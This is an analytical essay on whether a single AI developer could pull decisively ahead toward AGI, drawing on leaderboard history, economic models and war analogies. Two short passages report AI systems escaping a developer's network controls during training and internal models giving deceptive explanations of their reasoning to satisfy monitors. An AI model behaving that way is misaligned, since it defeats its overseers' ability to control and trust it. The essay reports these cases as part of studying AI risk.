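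Sharpe does not think all of this is achievable now, and he considers an immediate pause on all frontier development neither feasible nor quite warranted. He repeats several arguments from the researcher Carl Shulman: a pause probably does more good close to AGI, a pause that accomplishes nothing makes the next one harder to get, and a pause that leaves out major developers gains little time. Sharpe also sees a danger in waiting, because a developer who breaks a late pause has less work left to reach AGI.

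He would prefer governments and companies to agree in advance on warning signs that would lead all of them to stop. A model escaping its developer's network controls during training seems a good candidate. When that happened in September, OpenAI stopped its models, but no agreement required anyone else to do the same.

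## The case that one developer will arrive first and pull ahead

A developer that stops training while its rivals carry on may fall a few weeks behind. That would hardly matter in most industries, but some people think it could matter a great deal in AI, because the first developer to automate its own research might pull away from everyone else.

The best-known version of the idea comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other areas "sufficient to enable [its holder] to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz quotes this definition in a critique for the research group Convergence Analysis. Leopold Aschenbrenner used the idea to advise the US government in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would be militarily decisive, and that even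 a few months might be enough if AI improves itself very quickly.

Aschenbrenner was writing about countries, but *AI 2027* tells a similar story about a company, OpenBrain, which keeps its best AI for its own research and stays ahead even after Chinese spies steal a model. Sytsma's RAND report, *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), cites an older argument by Daniel Kokotajlo that a decisive advantage could arise even if AI improved gradually.

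### How a small lead could grow

The argument starts with a developer a few months ahead of its rivals. The developer trains an AI that can do research and runs thousands of copies of it. Research speeds up, so the next model arrives sooner and is better at research than the last. The developer keeps this model to itself for a while, so rivals can't use it or train their own models on its answers. Meanwhile, the developer's products improve and bring in more revenue, which it spends on chips to run more copies and more experiments.

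A company that keeps a model to itself earns nothing directly from it, but can use it to build other products. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a September post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex. He wrote that before its general release, GPT-6 Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage", and that it had raised productivity enough to bring some plans forward by six months. This is one manager's remark in the week his company launched the model, and shipping some products six months early does not necessarily mean being six months ahead in research.

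Turning revenue into computing power also takes time. Sytsma cites construction times of 15 months to five and a half years for data centres, and longer for chip factories. A developer with a three-month lead would have to outbid its rivals for chips and buildings that already exist.

### Three months at ten times the pace

Imagine that the leader automates its research three months before its nearest rival and then makes progress ten times as fast as before. By the time the rival has automated its own research, the leader has made

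3 months × 10 = 30 months

of ordinary progress. Its AI was three months better than the rival's at the start and is now two and a half years better.

But the rival now speeds up tenfold as well, so it needs only three months to reach the point where the leader is today. It is still three months behind on the calendar, but each month of lead now represents more progress than it did before research was automated.

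The table shows the gap in months of ordinary progress under different assumptions. The 2.2-fold limit comes from the earlier example in which AI did all the human work instantly but experiments still had to wait for chips.

| What happens | Gap when the rival automates its research | Gap three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Both speed up tenfold | 30 months | 30 months |
| Both speed up twofold | 6 months | 6 months |
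| A shortage of chips limits both to a 2.2-fold speed-up | 6.6 months | 6.6 months |
| Each speeds up tenfold for three months, then only twofold | 30 months | 6 months |
| The leader speeds up tenfold, but the rival has fewer chips and speeds up fivefold | 30 months | 45 months |
| The rival has as many chips and steals the leader's newest model on the day it automates its research | None | None |

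A twofold speed-up, about what METR estimates for Anthropic's overall progress today, gains the leader very little. But the speed-up might keep growing. If it started at two and doubled every three months, the leader would be ahead by almost nine months of normal-speed progress when the rival arrived, and by 69 months of it at the end of the leader's first year of automated research. Even then, the rival would be only three months behind in calendar time.

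If chips limit how far research can speed up, and both developers reach that limit, the rival makes up most of what it lost. But if the leader has more chips, the gap can widen. A rival that manages only a fivefold speed-up also falls further behind in time, from three months to nine after a year. So the leader can pull away in both time and ability only if something keeps the rival slower. The leader might buy up the available chips, hire the best researchers or persuade a government to restrict its competitors.

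Theft could erase a developer's lead. Aschenbrenner thinks security at American AI companies is so poor that China could steal the finished model and use it to start its own rapid improvement. A thief willing to take more risks could overtake its victim. Suppose the leader limits itself to five times the ordinary rate of progress so that it can check each model for safety, while the thief, with the same number of chips, moves at ten times the ordinary rate. After three months, the thief would be ahead by 15 months of ordinary progress.

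### What the public models do not reveal

Anyone measuring today's leads has to rely mostly on released models, which can be months out of date. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that outperformed Mythos 5, its best public model at the time. Model 2 had finished training in July. The Indian Express, citing METR's study of the company, reports that two more internal systems, Model 3 and Model 4, had finished by October. Some of these may be early versions of models Anthropic has since released, as dprkay suspects.

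OpenAI has such models too. In late November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who think AI's power is growing faster than people's ability to control it. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that both companies' unreleased models are far more capable than their public ones. An unreleased version of Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model produced proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems.

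Different release habits can hide a lead completely. If one company releases its models six months after training and another after two, and they release equally good models on the same day, the company that waits longer is four months ahead. Its newest internal model may be better than anything its rival has.

Companies can also get more out of the same model than their customers do. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, estimates that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power to run their own models as outsiders do. That figure is clearly rough, but OpenAI's own numbers show heavy use. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at customer prices.

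All this is good evidence that outsiders underestimate what the best AI can do, but much weaker evidence that one developer is far ahead, because at least two developers have hidden models and nobody has published a comparison. Anthropic's redactions from METR's report may be slight evidence of a lead, since Sam McCandlish's defence of them implies that Anthropic knows something its rivals do not. But the rivals may have found the same methods and also kept them secret.

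An unreleased model also helps its developer only as far as staff can trust it. Some of the most advanced internal systems give deceptive explanations of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. A company that has to check everything such a model does will not get a tenfold speed-up from it.

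### When an economic lead becomes permanent

Sytsma tries to work out when a lead would last. He defines a *decisive economic advantage* as a situation in which the leader's advantages reinforce themselves, so that the follower cannot restore the balance soon enough to matter. He models two competing economic blocs, such as groups of countries, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have.

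Left alone, these gaps tend to shrink. The follower copies ideas, invests and eventually adopts the same tools, as has happened with most technologies that spread through an economy. One common view among economists is that AGI would spread in the same way, and that only the speed is uncertain. Sytsma's central estimate, based on studies of how quickly research goes out of date, is that a lead in technology shrinks by about 15% a year, so it would take more than four years to halve.

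A lead becomes permanent in the model if some feedback is stronger than this fading. The simplest case is recursive self-improvement, in which having better AI makes the leader's AI improve faster than the follower's. Another comes from use. Widespread use teaches the leader how to improve its AI, and better AI spreads more widely. The gap then grows if

*β* × *ρ* > *f*_tech × *f*_use

where *β* is how strongly a gap in use widens the gap in technology each year, *ρ* is how strongly a gap in technology widens the gap in use, and the two *f* terms are the rates at which those gaps fade by themselves. With fading rates of 15% and 20% a year, the right-hand side is 0.03. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the lead disappears. If they are both 0.3, it is 0.09 and the lead keeps growing.

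The remaining way to pull ahead is through hardware. A chip shortage slows the leader, but it also protects the leader if its extra income lets it buy chips faster than the follower can. If both started with the same computing power, and the leader's grew fourfold a year while the follower's grew threefold, the leader would have 1.8 times as much as the follower after two years.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different settings, each run covering 20 years. Only 20–24% of runs returned to balance, whether the head start lasted three months or two years. In about half of all runs, the leader's income became at least 100 times the follower's. The rest diverged slowly, and after 20 years the leader in those runs was on average about 30% richer.

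Sytsma makes clear that these shares are not probabilities, because many of the settings are guesses. The most important setting is how strongly a technology gap widens itself. He drew its value uniformly from −0.3 to +0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed that a lead would reinforce itself. Around 78% of those runs produced the hundredfold gap, compared with 5 or 6% of the others. The model therefore shows that recursive self-improvement would be enough to make a lead last, but it gives little reason to think that such feedback exists.

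The upper end of the range is also generous. To get it, Sytsma assumed that only the leader has automated its research, that this speeds up its software progress fourfold, and that both remain true for the simulation's 20 years. But a follower that automated its research three months later would get the same speed-up.

A short delay between the leader and the follower can't easily explain a hundredfold gap. If the follower takes the same path three months later, the leader's economy would have to grow a hundredfold every three months to be 100 times as large. At 30% growth a year, which economists call explosive, the follower would have to be more than 17 years behind. Something would have to hold the follower back for a long time, and the hardware route is the most plausible candidate in the model.

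It is also the easiest to interrupt. Sytsma tested a strong package of restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and construction, and found that acting earlier worked better. When the restrictions started with the leader's income already at five times the follower's, they prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without recursive self-improvement, but in only about 12% of cases with it.

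The results apply less well to companies than to blocs. A company's researchers can leave for a rival, and its customers can buy from several suppliers at once. The model also assumes that AGI can do all human work and stays under control.

### A single government-backed project

Government policy could create a single leading developer. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Mateusz notes that Garrison Lovely criticised the commission for citing no evidence that China was trying to build AGI for a decisive advantage. An American project might give China a reason to start doing so.

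Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would change if Western governments merged their AGI efforts. American companies would no longer race one another. The benefit might be modest, though, because teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could slow the race without a merger. Separate companies also have some reason to compete on safety and to expose one another's failures.

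The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. If three companies with equal numbers of chips merged and pooled them when effective compute was growing ninefold a year, the threefold increase would equal about six months of progress. A longer lead could allow the United States to slow down later, when safety work matters most. Aschenbrenner wants a lead for the same reason, and imagines using six months of it to make superintelligence safe. A developer only three months ahead would fall three months behind if it did that.

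But pooling chips gives only a one-time gain, and China could pool its own. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow the American project. China might also try to sabotage it, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the project as necessary to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause.

Forethought is equally unsure about security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get more help from government security agencies. It would also be a more tempting target, and attackers might start earlier, before its defences were ready. If it grew larger than the companies it replaced combined, it would have more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves from stealing models than to stop China, which has the resources to keep trying.

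Forethought tentatively concludes that merging AI projects into one would probably be harmful on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power. Nobody outside the merged project would have comparable AI, so fewer people could detect that someone had secretly made its models loyal to a small group. The project would also have less reason to sell its best AI to anyone else. Forethought stresses that these conclusions are very uncertain, and it wrote before the incidents of 2026 gave governments more reason to intervene.

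### From a large lead to domination

If AGI has a clear threshold, some developer will almost certainly reach it first. METR and the AI companies are measuring how much AI speeds up research, which provides indirect evidence about whether that developer could stay ahead. The claim that a large lead would give it control over rivals has the least evidence, because nobody has superintelligence and the argument relies on comparisons with past wars.

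Aschenbrenner's main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with military technology 20 to 30 years ahead defeated it in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

With that roughly tenfold speed-up, a lead of two to three years would produce the same technological gap as in 1991. A three-month lead would produce a gap of only two and a half years, and the 6–12 months by which Chinese models trail American ones would produce a gap of five to ten years. To make 25 years of progress in three months, the leader would need a hundredfold speed-up in weapons development as well as software, and it would also have to manufacture the drones and missile interceptors. Aschenbrenner suggests that superhuman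 hacking could disable an enemy's forces without waiting for new weapons, which would make a lead of months much more dangerous.

Mateusz objects that much stronger powers have often failed to impose their will. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and post-2003 Iraq, but failed to get the political outcomes it wanted. He also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have driven off visitors with Stone Age weapons. That example is weak, since no modern state has had much reason to force its way in. The wars are stronger evidence, although a superintelligence might be better at politics and policing than an occupying army.

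Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner believes that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines and that swarms of tiny drones could sabotage a rival's missiles before launch, whereas James Fearon expects well-prepared nuclear forces to survive. The attacker would need to be extraordinarily reliable. If a rival had 300 warheads and the attack had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all would be

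0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5%, and on average three warheads would survive.

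## The case that several developers will arrive close together

No AI company has yet had a lead anywhere near that large. Since early 2024, the best public model has usually been overtaken within about two months, and several companies have stayed close behind the leader. People who expect several developers to build AGI at nearly the same time think this will continue.

### Who has led since GPT-4

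Epoch AI has worked out which model had the highest score on its Capabilities Index (ECI) at each point since March 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead among them was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

These figures make the competition look closer than it was, because the model that takes the lead often comes from the company that already held it. GPT-5, for example, lost the lead after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, another OpenAI model. The table groups the models by company, using Epoch AI's published scores and release dates.

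| Company | Took the lead with | Date | Led for about |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 352 days |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 40 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 72 days |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 84 days |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | September 2024 | 194 days |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 22 days |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 2025 | 216 days |
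| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 23 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Still ahead in mid-June 2026 |

The lead passed between companies only about eight times. After GPT-4 lost its long-held lead, OpenAI was still ahead about 80% of the time, and neither rival led for as long as three months. No other company led.

The margins were often tiny. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that scored 155.6 and 155.9. In June, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160, but Epoch AI's list of leaders has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.3 to 161.0. Epoch AI explains that adding new models and benchmarks can slightly change the scores of old ones, so the lead can switch between the companies without either releasing anything.

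According to Epoch AI, the top score rises by 14 points a year, so one point corresponds to a little under four weeks of progress.

### The ranking at the end of 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and Fable 5.1 scored 164, a gap equal to about seven weeks of progress. But Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on programming alone. The two models tied at 53 on a separate index from Artificial Analysis (2026), though Astra cost less than half as much per task.

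Google later took first place on that second index with Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 passed it with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the following week. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes those two models as the top two on the ECI. She tested them and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

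The best model depends on the kind of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design and law, but thought it was bad at software engineering. Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 on business workflows by 53.9% to 51.4% but lost to it on programming by 61.2% to 69.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

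The milestones require different skills, so a different developer could be first to each one. For example, Anthropic could build the first Automated Coder, while Google or OpenAI could build the first system able to do every office job.

### How far behind the followers are

Most of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies. Epoch AI found that these models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

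The four-month figure relies on a lenient test of whether an open model has caught up. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring the open model to have a higher score gives a lag of six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

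Any lag of this kind also measures only how long it took to match an older model. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index 3.4 months after OpenAI had released GPT-5.4. But Fable 5 was already nine points higher, and the 3.4-month lag didn't show how long Z.ai would need to match it.

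The lag is longer on some specialised tests. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in hacking and other cyber skills. Open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. The UK AI Security Institute has estimated a lag of four to seven months for two Chinese models, but only on cyber tasks.

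Some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, so the open-weight figures don't cover those models. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 on the ECI in May 2026, just below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released six months earlier. That six-month gap is at the short end of Amodei's 6–12 month estimate.

A model six months behind the leader is still useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. If AGI followed the same pattern, the first developer might have only six months to charge high prices before a cheaper competitor appeared.

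### What keeps the gaps small

Methods spread quickly, even when companies try to keep them secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, without publishing how it had trained it. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, which scored four points higher than o1-preview on the ECI, and published both the model and the method. Google took the overall lead two months after that. So one of the biggest advances of recent years kept OpenAI in front for a little over six months. Researchers elsewhere knew from OpenAI's release that such a model was possible, and finding that out is often a large part of the difficulty.

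Better methods can also make up for a shortage of chips. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 100 times as much computation to train Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for R1, yet the two scored almost the same, 139.1 and 139.7. R1's score may somewhat overstate its ability, because there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. Even so, Grok 3 should have scored much higher than R1 if computing power were all that mattered.

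Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees, including Amodei, founded Anthropic, and California law makes it very hard for companies to stop staff from joining a competitor. Meta is the clearest recent case of a company using recruitment to catch up. Its Llama 4 Maverick was 12 points behind the leader in April 2025. That summer Meta hired Alexandr Wang and recruited heavily from its rivals, and a year after Llama 4 its new model, Muse Spark, was about three points behind. Meta also spent a lot on computing power, so hiring doesn't explain all of the improvement.

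A follower can also train its model on a leader's answers, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek openly used it to improve smaller models with answers from its own R1 model. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had also trained on answers from OpenAI's models. Distillation is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently, but it works only if the follower can get the leader's answers, and it is better for getting close to the leader than for overtaking it.

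The leading companies also buy chips and memory from largely the same suppliers, so a new generation of hardware usually reaches several of them within months.

### Earlier cases of simultaneous invention

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. For example, Galileo and three other observers discovered sunspots at about the same time, soon after the invention of the telescope. Ogburn and Thomas argued that capable people are always available, so an invention tends to appear once the earlier inventions it depends on exist. AI developers are in a similar position today because they have the same published research and similar chips.

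Robert Merton later collected 264 such cases, and the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared them with a simple model of chance. Imagine 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. The chance that exactly *k* people reach for a particular apple is roughly

P(*k*) = e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

where *m*, the average number of people per apple, is 1. On average, nobody reaches for 368 of the apples, one person reaches for another 368, and two or more reach for 264. Exactly two people reach for 184 of them, close to the 179 pairs in Merton's collection.

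Simultaneous invention is common in this model, but 58% of picked apples still have only one picker. That share falls to 16% if an average of three people reach for each apple. AGI developers don't choose their targets at random. At least three well-funded companies are trying to build the same thing, so it would be surprising if only one of them ever could.

This evidence is much weaker on how close together developers would arrive. Ogburn and Thomas counted Newton and Leibniz as inventing calculus independently, although Newton did so about ten years earlier. Large secret projects can also finish years apart. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, even though spies had given it many details of the American design. A four-year gap between the first and second AGI would not count as "close together" for this question. Historians also notice the second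 inventor more readily when two people fight over the credit, so lists like Ogburn and Thomas's probably overstate how often inventors finish at almost the same time.

### Predicting which company will be first

The best-known forecasts estimate when somebody will build AGI, not who will build it. Neither Metaculus's question nor the Forecasting Research Institute's depends on which company succeeds. *AI 2027* uses an invented company to avoid singling out a real one. Betting markets such as Polymarket do offer bets on companies, but the most popular of these are on which company will have the top-ranked model at the end of a given month. A company's price in such a market depends heavily on release schedules, so it is a poor estimate of the company's chance of building AGI first.

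The record since GPT-4 gives some reason to favour OpenAI. Someone who predicted in 2023 that it would be ahead two years later would have been right on most days. But those days are not independent, so this amounts to one successful prediction about one company. Companies also improve at very different rates, according to Epoch AI's scores.

| Company | Earlier model | Later model | Gain in about a year |
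|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 21.5 points |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 13.7 points |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B, April 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 13.6 points |
| OpenAI | o1, December 2024 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 12.0 points |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 10.2 points |
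| xAI | Grok 3, April 2025 | Grok 4.3 Beta, April 2026 | 9.9 points |

The standard deviation of these gains is about four points. Suppose one company leads by two points, as OpenAI did in September, and that every company improves at the same average rate, with independent variation of four points a year. After two years, the difference between the leader and a single rival has a standard deviation of

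4 × √2 × √2 = 8 points

The two-point lead is only a quarter of that, so the leader has a 60% chance of still being ahead, compared with 50% if the two had started level. With three rivals, each two points behind, its chance of being first is about 35%, compared with 25% if all four had started level.

The assumption that all developers improve at the same average rate is doubtful. A company with more money or better researchers might improve faster every year, which would make it more likely to be first. But the evidence for such an advantage would be a long record of faster progress or a much larger supply of chips, not first place in this month's ranking.

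### Why the next leads might be larger

The strongest objection is that nearly all of this record comes from a period when people did the research, whereas Anthropic estimates that Claude now leads about a quarter of the company's work. If AI is starting to greatly speed up a developer's own research, the gaps between developers in 2024 are poor evidence about the gaps in 2028. The usual ways of catching up could also stop working if companies kept their best models private, because rivals would have nothing to copy and might not know what was possible.

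The record also covers only models with enough public test results. Epoch AI lists an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview but gives it no score. OpenAI was ahead on published ECI scores in spring 2026, but Mythos Preview's long time horizon in METR's tests suggests that Anthropic may already have had the better model. Unreleased models can make the gaps between the leading companies look larger or smaller than they are. For open-weight developers, the record probably understates how far they trail, because the closed companies have stronger models they haven't released.

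This objection is a good reason not to assume that gaps will stay at a few months, but it doesn't show that they are growing. Several companies are automating their research at once, and secrecy can hide a rival's progress as well as a leader's. The open-weight lag has risen from three months to four, which is slight evidence of a widening gap, but not of one between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

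Researchers looking for a growing lead should measure it in months as well as points, because the gap in points widens whenever everyone speeds up, even if the follower is no further behind in time. If the lag grew from six months to twelve, the leader would be pulling away. It would be further evidence if one company held the ECI lead for more than a year by a margin larger than the uncertainty in the scores, which no company has done in the index's record.

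Either change would show up late in public scores. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could give both companies' newest internal models the same private tests every few months and publish only how many months one company is ahead of the other. This would measure the lead that matters most for who builds AGI first, without revealing how either company trains its models.
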